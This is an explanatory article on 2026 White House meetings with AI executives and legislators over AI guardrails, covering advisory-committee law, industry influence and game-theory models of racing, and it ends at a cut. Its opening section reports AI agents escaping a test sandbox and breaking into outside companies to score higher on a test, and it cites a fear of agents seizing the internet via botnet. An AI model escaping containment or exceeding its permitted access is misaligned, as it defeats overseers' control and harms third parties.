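# White House meetings with AI company leaders and legislators on AI guardrails: how they work and what they have achieved

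## The calls for a White House meeting on AI guardrails

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had lunch at the White House with the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the guests included Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The meeting ended with the President and six companies signing a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Johnson did not promise legislation afterwards.

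This kind of meeting is a convening, in which a government official brings together companies, legislators or others to discuss a policy question. It makes no law itself. The subject on 29 September was guardrails, meaning limits and checks on how companies build, test, release and use AI models. Some guardrails are based on law, while others are based on voluntary commitments, which are public promises a company makes to a government. Breaking such a promise carries no penalty of its own.

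The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; Google, led by Sundar Pichai; Meta, led by Zuckerberg; and Elon Musk's xAI. They are rivals, and until the summer of 2026 few people expected several of their leaders to ask for a slowdown in the same week.

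### The July incident and the employee letter

The pressure for a meeting began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and these were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that OpenAI had paused its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

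On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. Amodei also signed the letter.

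The signers reasoned that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They saw every company and country as under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had yet built the tools to slow everyone at once. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quoted their request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

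That is a much weaker request than a pause. The signers wanted a working way to slow AI development but left open when anyone should use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* draws this distinction and notes that the signers did not agree among themselves. The letter's modest request probably helps explain why so many people from competing firms signed it. OpenAI also backed it as a company and, in a statement that thezvi reprinted, said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". The letter therefore gave Washington the job of organizer, but it contained no date, list of participants or plan for a meeting.

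### Amodei's call and the reluctance in Washington

In early September, chief executives began to issue warnings that had previously come from staff. OpenAI published a long statement supporting mandatory national safety requirements. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

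Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had sharply sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei granted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faulty aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Much of the case for haste depends on this worry, which he did not present as a measured forecast. He also pointed to milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

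The plan had three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step leads toward a government meeting because, Amodei wrote, some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

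Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others proposed one. Researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then, so the extra time would have been of little use. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed, and OpenAI matched the commitment on outside evaluators. Other chief executives did not join them. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, described some as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg said each company already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace.

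Republican leaders responded coolly. On Monday 14 September Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance urged caution. Johnson thought the fears of human extinction were overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would give China the lead. These remarks come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

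Prospects were little better in the Senate. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted that it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September. Democrats were more eager. House Democrats met privately on AI the same day, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with experts for colleagues the next day. Neither event brought the President and the heads of the AI companies together.

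### Who proposed a meeting, and on what terms

Of the many people who demanded action on AI that month, few proposed a meeting of the President, legislators and company heads, and fewer attached terms to it. The clearest plan came from Johnson, who said on 15 September that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. He did not say which companies would come. He later said the purpose was to discuss the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play in that". He did not make an agreement the goal or set a deadline for one.

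Two weeks later, on 24 September, Curi (2026) first reported the date in *Trump, Johnson and tech CEOs to meet on AI Sept. 29*. The guest list was still unclear that evening, according to ABC News' *Trump, House Speaker Johnson expected to meet with tech CEOs on AI* (2026). Trump had meanwhile promised a new "AI Force" and an AI czar, but repeated that the danger was a hoax. Some of the guests had access to Trump before the lunch. Altman, Zuckerberg and several other chief executives attended the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping on 24 September, and Amodei dined with Trump on the Sunday before the meeting, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Johnson now described the aim as a balance between innovation and oversight, as summarized in KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*.

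On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the terms together, and third parties would be able to verify them (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Of the September requests, this one is the most specific about what the companies should agree to and when. It gave the President and Congress no role in the negotiation, though the legislators said the framework was no replacement for government action.

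Members of Congress also wrote to Trump about his summit with Xi. On 23 September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked for a formal US–China agreement on guardrails and on standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. They wanted human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verifying the terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The next day a bipartisan House group, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), called for US–China coordination on testing and incident reporting. Both letters used the word "guardrails" or similar terms, but they concerned talks between governments and did not request the 29 September lunch.

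So the two officials behind the meeting were the ones who had said most plainly that they saw little need for new rules. Those who wanted limits had mostly asked for something other than a meeting. Amodei had asked for government backing of an agreement among companies, the state legislators for a negotiated framework, and many Democrats for legislation. A meeting that began this way was likely to produce an accord without legal force.

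From 29 September, the demands turned to what would follow the meeting. That day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the November elections, and otherwise take up the issue in the session after them. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that Democrats were still seeking answers about an AI framework the administration had not made public. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. A specific proposal for a second meeting, with named participants, an agenda and a deadline, is hard to find in that autumn's public statements.

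### How a convening differs from other formats

Government has slower, more formal ways to handle a question like this. They differ mainly in what participants must disclose and whether they can produce a binding result.

In a congressional hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public and always for the record. It can subpoena them, and a witness who knowingly lies commits a crime. Amodei testified at a hearing before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023. A hearing gives the committee evidence for a bill but does not require the witness to change anything. Guests at a White House lunch do not testify, and they can decline to attend or to answer questions.

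A commission is a body that Congress or the President appoints to study a question and report, often by a fixed date. Its members work for months or years, usually hear from many sides, and then give advice. There is already a good deal of advice on AI policy. In 2024, a bipartisan working group of senators that Chuck Schumer formed when he was majority leader recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but ABC News noted that there was little follow-up.

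Of the four formats, only formal rulemaking can bind companies directly. An agency with authority from Congress publishes a proposed rule, takes written public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. (Lawyers call this procedure "informal" or "notice-and-comment" rulemaking and reserve "formal" for a rarer kind with trial-like hearings.) The process often takes more than a year. Without a law that gives an agency power over frontier models, rulemaking cannot cover most of what Amodei and the state legislators wanted.

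A White House meeting avoids nearly all of this procedure, so it can be arranged quickly. For the same reason, any agreement reached there depends on the attendees' willingness to carry it out.

### The arguments for and against meeting

Supporters of early talks argue mainly that AI will advance faster than government can respond, which is why Bores and colleagues asked the companies to act at once. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is roughly right, a rulemaking or commission that began in September 2026 could easily finish too late. Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told the Associated Press that "delay is going to prove very costly".

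Past emergencies partly support this argument. According to the same Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, the George W. Bush administration and congressional Democrats acted together in the financial crisis, as did the first Trump administration and Democrats during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, however, the President accepted that there was an emergency, and the two sides worked together through Congress. By the time of the September lunch, the House had left Washington until after the elections, and Trump was still calling the danger a hoax.

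A meeting can also give officials information that companies have and they mostly lack, such as what unreleased models have done in testing. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, saw the lunch partly as a way to learn from companies. He doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation, but thought that "convening the industry" could show which self-imposed rules companies were able to work within, perhaps with some form of certification. How much officials learn depends on how candid the guests are. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organizations complained in a 16 September letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

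A meeting can also produce a valuable public promise. A chief executive who signs a document beside the President and several competitors will find it awkward to back out, and journalists and legislators can check the company's conduct against the text. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests that the obligation is moral rather than legal. That may be enough for steps the companies were already inclined to take, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's admission of outside evaluators, but it is less likely to hold a company to a promise that is expensive to keep.

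Critics worry that a meeting takes the place of law. On 29 September Johnson answered a question about legislation by praising the industry's "statement of principles". The same day, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked a request to pass a bill with enforceable standards. The timing suggests that the lunch may have hurt the bill's chances, but does not prove it. Johnson had favored self-regulation two weeks earlier, and Cruz said he objected because the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. Critics have a stronger case that the accord gave opponents of legislation something to cite in their favor.

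A related concern is publicity, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and a photograph with the President is useful to any company seeking investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but observed that Amodei's company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, however sincere its leaders. Schatz made a similar point on the Senate floor, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily restrain themselves at the expense of shareholders. In the coalition's letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies treated voluntary transparency as progress but insisted that government, not the companies, must set the standards.

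Tillis accepted part of this. He wanted the industry to begin with a kind of "Manhattan Project" on self-regulation, and consequences for companies that broke the resulting rules, some of which Congress could write into law. Schatz and the coalition want Congress to set the binding standard first. They disagree with Tillis largely about the order, and which order is better depends on whether companies that have written their own rules will later accept a law with penalties or cite those rules as a reason not to have one.

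## Who calls the meeting, who attends and what must be public

The official who calls a meeting chooses the guests and the subject, and can present the guests with a draft agreement. Johnson used the word "summon" in 2026, as did AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023) for an earlier meeting under President Joe Biden, but the word has no legal force.

### What a President can do by convening

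A President can publicize what the guests agree to and can order federal agencies to act. On 4 May 2023, the day of the Biden administration's meeting, AFP reported that the White House was also announcing $140 million for AI research and a system for assessing AI models in cooperation with the companies. The research money did not depend on anything the guests said.

Binding the companies is much harder. The Constitution lets the President recommend laws, but Congress can ignore the recommendation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it mostly reaches private companies through powers Congress has already given those agencies, or through the terms on which the government buys goods and services.

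Inviting the Speaker does not change this. Johnson has much control over which bills reach the House floor, but he cannot commit other House members and has no say in the Senate.

### When a group becomes an advisory committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, or FACA, is the main law on what the executive branch must disclose when it takes advice from a group of outsiders. Congress passed it in 1972, worried that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public could not see how they worked. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report by Congress's research service, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023. Presidential directives accounted for only 3 percent of them. The committees advise federal officials, who make the final decisions.

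FACA's definition of an advisory committee covers any committee, council, conference, panel, task force or similar group that a statute creates, or that the President or an agency "established or utilized" to get the group's advice. A group counts as "utilized" only if the executive branch actually manages or controls it. An industry forum that companies set up and run therefore falls outside the Act, even if officials listen to it closely. The Act also excludes groups whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. It does not apply when senators invite executives to a forum of their own, because senators are not part of the executive branch.

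A group that meets the definition takes on a series of duties. The current version, which dates from December 2025, appears in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The main steps are these:

1. The committee files a charter before it first meets. The charter states its purpose, its expected cost, the expertise it needs and the official who will receive its advice.
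2. The officials who choose the members make sure that they are "fairly balanced" in their points of view.
3. The committee announces each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead. The earlier rule required fifteen, according to Stuessy, in *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.
4. Members of the public can attend and can file written statements.
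5. The committee keeps detailed minutes, including a list of those present, and the chair certifies them within 90 days.

The regulation also exempts some gatherings from all of these requirements, including roundtables, listening sessions and other meetings at which officials want individual views instead of a joint recommendation. It also exempts meetings at which an agency is "assisting the private sector in developing guidance for itself". That is a fair description of the September 2026 lunch, which ended with companies signing a statement of their own responsibilities.

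FACA applies to advice to the government, and a company's promise about its own conduct is not advice, although a lawyer could argue that companies signing a single text had acted as a group. The lunch was also a single event with no standing membership, which mattered a great deal to the court that interpreted the Act in 1993.

### The Clinton and Cheney cases

In January 1993 President Bill Clinton created a task force on health care reform, chaired by Hillary Clinton and otherwise made up of senior officials. It held one public hearing and met in private at least 20 times. Groups representing physicians and health care consumers, and a group that promotes ethics in government, sued for access. They argued, and a district judge agreed, that Hillary Clinton was a private citizen, so not all of the task force's members were federal employees.

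In 1993, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton*. It read "full-time officer or employee" to include the President's spouse, partly because Congress already funded staff for a spouse who helps with the President's duties. This reading also let the court avoid deciding whether Congress may regulate how a President takes confidential advice. Judge James Buckley agreed with the result but thought the Act's wording did not allow that reading.

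The part of the opinion more relevant to AI meetings concerns a working group beneath the task force, made up of about 300 federal employees, 40 temporary ones and an unknown number of consultants from medicine, universities and business. The court held that FACA applies when officials ask for advice from people "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". It looked for an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. A consultant who attends regularly and participates fully counts as a member, even without any power to decide, but one who comes to a single meeting does not. The judges did not have enough facts to classify the working group, so they sent that question back to the lower court.

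Lawsuits over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force undid much of the rule about consultants, at least for committees inside the White House. President George W. Bush set up the task force in January 2001, named only federal officials to it and received its report five months later. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, and Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, alleged that outsiders, including energy executives, had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The plaintiffs hoped that proving this would make the group's activities and recommendations public, according to the National Security Archive (2005), which supported greater disclosure in the case. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court in 2004 without settling who counted as a member, which Amar called a missed opportunity in *Cheney Decision*.

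All eight judges who reheard the case then ruled for Cheney. Under the D.C. Circuit's *In re Cheney* (2005), a committee in the Executive Office of the President counts as wholly federal if the President gives no outsider a vote, or a veto if the committee works by consensus. Outsiders may attend and persuade the committee to change its mind. The judges compared them to the aides who accompany cabinet secretaries. A President who appoints only federal employees can thus "easily create an advisory body whose internal communications will remain confidential". FindLaw's *The Decision Dismissing the Lawsuit Against Vice President Dick Cheney* criticized the ruling and noted that Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron, could have attended meetings without triggering the Act.

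On this reasoning, FACA does not cover the task force announced in October 2026 if only federal officials vote in it, even if company heads attend every session. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt committees under that office on national security grounds.

The Act is hard to enforce in any case. The D.C. Circuit doubted in 1993 that a judge could apply the "fairly balanced" requirement, because the Act gives no standard for measuring balance. In 2005 the same court dismissed the Cheney suits because the plaintiffs had not shown a clear duty to disclose.

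### Who was in the room

Few legal rules govern whom officials invite, so their guest lists have differed widely. The table compares the two White House meetings with the first AI Insight Forum, a closed session that Schumer held on 13 September 2023.

| | White House, May 2023 | First Senate AI forum, September 2023 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Vice President Kamala Harris, other officials and, briefly, Biden | None among the main participants | Trump and several Cabinet members |
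| Companies | Chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and IBM, as well as Elon Musk and others | Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Jeff Bezos, Musk and others |
| Democratic legislators | None reported | Schumer and Martin Heinrich as hosts, with many colleagues | None reported |
| Republican legislators | None reported | Mike Rounds and Todd Young as hosts, with many colleagues | Mike Johnson |
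| Civil society | None reported | Maya Wiley, of a civil rights coalition, Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, and others | None reported |
| Researchers | None reported | Deborah Raji, University of California, Berkeley, among others | None reported |
| Labor | None reported | Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO union federation, Randi Weingarten of a teachers' union, and others | None reported |

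The Biden administration met with other groups separately, after its May meeting with the companies, so those groups were not there to answer the companies' claims. According to a September 2023 White House fact sheet, Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July.

The Senate forum was the only one of the three to include every type of participant except the executive branch, but company heads far outnumbered researchers there. Researchers are not always independent of industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for or taken funding from big technology companies. It also criticizes a well-known paper on AI policy for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors.

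### Evidence on industry influence

The evidence on whether it matters who attends is mostly indirect. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, academia, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

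Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Experts pointed to companies' control over information in nine interviews and to the status of company leaders in seven. One expert said elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Some also saw voluntary commitments as a form of agenda-setting, because legislators may start from what the companies have already promised.

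Wei and colleagues counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy that goes against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think this had happened in US AI policy. They worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to shut out competitors.

The study is limited by its small sample, its use of personal referrals to find some experts, and a list that may have prompted certain answers. It also reports what experts believe about influence, without measuring the effect on any policy. For example, one interviewee noted that Schumer's top aide had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first Senate forum. The interviewee may have been right to be suspicious, but the order of events does not show that the aide's move led to the second representative.

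*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including private meetings outside regulated channels. It reports 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

That figure is weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample.

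Unlike invited meetings, written comments to federal agencies are open to anyone. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed federal AI rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

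An official who meets only with companies is therefore likely to miss much of the published evidence. But Tran and colleagues counted citations, which cannot capture what companies know from their own unpublished tests. An open process also does not guarantee that public comments have influence. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

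### What happened when agencies negotiated rules

Negotiated rulemaking is a more direct test of what happens when the government brings affected parties together to write something. Under a 1990 law, an agency can form a committee of companies, advocacy groups, unions and others to draft a regulation by consensus. The committee normally has no more than 25 members and must follow FACA. The agency then publishes the draft for public comment, like any other proposed rule. Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits.

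The legal scholar Cary Coglianese found little sign in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that negotiating rules saves time or reduces lawsuits. Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for ordinary ones. Opponents challenged half of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about 26 percent of its significant rules overall. Coglianese argued that seeking consensus creates new disputes, for example over who gets a seat and what the final agreement meant.

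Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had included cases that were not real negotiations, and that several of the lawsuits were minor or had little to do with what the committees had agreed. Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time needed by about a third. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein also defended the method that year, using interviews with participants in the agency's rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and said they had learned more from it.

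Twelve rules are too few to settle the dispute, especially since the agency chose which rules to negotiate. Coglianese's figures still give good reason to doubt that an agreement among participants will prevent later conflict. Harter's defense also offers limited support for the September 2026 lunch, because it concerned committees that included opposing interests, had to meet in public, and produced drafts that still went through public comment.

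### Candor and access

The best reason to keep a meeting small and private is that people speak more openly. In the 1993 case the D.C. Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's warning, from its ruling on Richard Nixon's tapes, that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". This concern is serious for AI because a chief executive is unlikely to describe a security flaw in an unreleased model in front of reporters, and publishing the details could help attackers.

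But chief executives may be almost as guarded in front of competitors. If officials want to know what a company has found in its own tests, a separate briefing is probably better than a lunch that includes its rivals. Privacy can also help a company say one thing in public and another to officials. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Officials may learn from hearing the private view, but without other experts present they have little to check it against. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

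FACA allows a committee to close all or part of a meeting if an official cites a specific legal exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. The committee must still keep minutes and publish a summary of its closed meetings at least once a year. It can also shorten the seven-day notice for national security reasons or in exceptional circumstances. Johnson announced the 2026 meeting two weeks before it took place, so there was probably time for a public notice with an agenda.

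Candor is a good reason to keep some discussions private, but not to invite only one kind of guest. Researchers, union leaders and Democratic legislators can also keep a conversation confidential, and all of these groups took part in Schumer's 2023 forum, which excluded the press and the public.

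## Why rival chief executives struggle to agree on limits

A company that trains its next model more slowly than its rivals may lose customers, staff and investors to them, but it may still prefer that everyone slow down. Whether these companies can keep to a limit depends on what each would gain by breaking it and what each expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers two standard descriptions of this problem, with different remedies.

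### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by breaking the deal, whatever the others do. A company that secretly exceeds an agreed limit gets ahead if its rivals keep to it and avoids falling behind if they don't. Every company therefore breaks the deal, although all would have done better if all had kept it. Trust does not help, because a company would cheat even if it were certain that its rivals would comply.

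In an assurance game, each company does best by keeping the deal as long as the others keep it too. A company breaks it only because it fears that another will. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but who can each catch a hare alone. The situation is stable if every company complies or if every company cheats, and no company can move the group from one to the other by acting alone.

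Which game the AI companies are in depends on what a company would do if it knew that all its rivals were complying. That choice depends most on the value of a head start. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, a lead of a few months could grow, which makes cheating more tempting. But a lead is worth little if rivals can copy an advance within weeks. The choice also depends on how much the company's leaders fear a disaster that would hurt them too, how soon cheating would be discovered, and whether a penalty would follow.

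Public statements are poor evidence on this point, because a chief executive in either game would want rivals to slow down and would say so. Actions that cost a company money, such as delaying a model, are better evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose six companies agree to a limit, and each company's payoff depends on who keeps the deal. The numbers here are invented. Each company gains 10 if all six keep the deal. A company that keeps it loses 5 if any other company breaks it, and a company that breaks it gains 4 whatever the others do. This is an assurance game, because a company that was sure the others would keep the deal would keep it too, gaining 10 instead of 4.

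Now suppose the company thinks each of the five others independently has a 0.90 chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is 0.90 to the fifth power, or 0.59. Keeping the deal is then worth 10 × 0.59 − 5 × 0.41, or about 3.9. Breaking it is worth 4, so the company breaks it. If it were slightly more confident in its rivals, it would keep the deal.

| Chance that each rival complies | Chance that all five comply | Value of keeping the deal | Value of breaking it |
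|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 9.3 | 4 |

If each of the five rivals has a 10 percent chance of cheating, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. With a single rival, the same doubt would leave the deal worth 8.5. Having more companies therefore makes agreement harder, even when each is fairly trustworthy.

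Verification by someone outside the company can raise each company's confidence in the others, and in this example a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is enough for a company to keep the deal. It can also catch cheating early, before the honest companies have lost much. If their loss fell from 5 to 1, a company would need a confidence of only about 0.85 to keep the deal. Verification can also make cheating less profitable, if companies caught cheating are penalized.

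Without a penalty, verification helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that cheating on five honest rivals had a payoff of 12 instead of 4, while complying had a payoff of 10. A company would then cheat even if inspectors proved that its rivals were complying. It would change its choice only if a fine, a lost contract or some other penalty brought the payoff for cheating below 10. Outside evaluators may therefore be enough for companies that merely distrust one another, but companies that would cheat anyway need a law or an equally strong deterrent.

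Real companies watch each other and answer to similar investors, so their choices are linked, whereas the example treats them as independent. If the five rivals always acted together, a 0.90 chance of compliance would be enough. A breach by the weakest company would also do less harm than one by the strongest, but the example treats them alike.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, first released in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. The model includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a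 team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 know each other's strength and feel full enmity, the weaker team will cut its safety almost to zero for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the stronger team can set its safety no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the weaker team has something to lose from a disaster even when its rival wins, so it takes fewer risks and the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.4.

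Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Their oddest result is that information can increase it too, because teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

That result doesn't necessarily count against verification, because an evaluator can confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without telling rivals how strong its models are. Confirming compliance without revealing a model's strength is harder when the limit is itself a limit on capability.

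The main objection to the model is that it leaves out most of what a government meeting could change. The teams cannot make agreements, no inspector visits them, and no court or regulator punishes carelessness. They also race only once, and the winner takes the prize. Real AI companies have so far released a series of systems and repeatedly overtaken each other. But if AI begins to build its own successors quickly, one company could gain a permanent lead, and the model would become more realistic.

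### When companies have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described a company as cooperating if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on safety, security and the study of social effects, even if it competes in everything else.

For two companies, they wrote the choice as a comparison of expected values. If *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

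*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the value of cooperating when the rival also cooperates, *b* of cooperating when the rival defects, *c* of defecting when the rival cooperates, and *d* of defecting when the rival also defects. In the six-company example, *p* is the chance that all five rivals comply, *a* is 10, *b* is −5, and *c* and *d* are both 4.

Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if they all cooperate, lose less if they cooperate and others don't, gain less from taking advantage of others, and fare worse if nobody cooperates. A company that shows trust in a rival also gives the rival a reason to return it.

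Askell and colleagues considered why drug companies, which also hurry to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company can pay. Regulators may also know too little to write good rules, and companies can avoid rules by moving to another country.

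The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this may be wrong, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better. They also treated companies as caring only about profit, which they did not believe, to examine a bad case. They treated cooperation as a deliberate yes-or-no choice that rivals can see, but a company can underspend on safety without meaning to, and rivals may disagree over whether it has broken an agreement.

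Cooperation is also easier over many rounds of the game than in a single round, because companies can build trust and punish cheating. But Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would leave few rounds. If Amodei is right that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026, companies have little time to build trust.

### What the companies wanted in 2026

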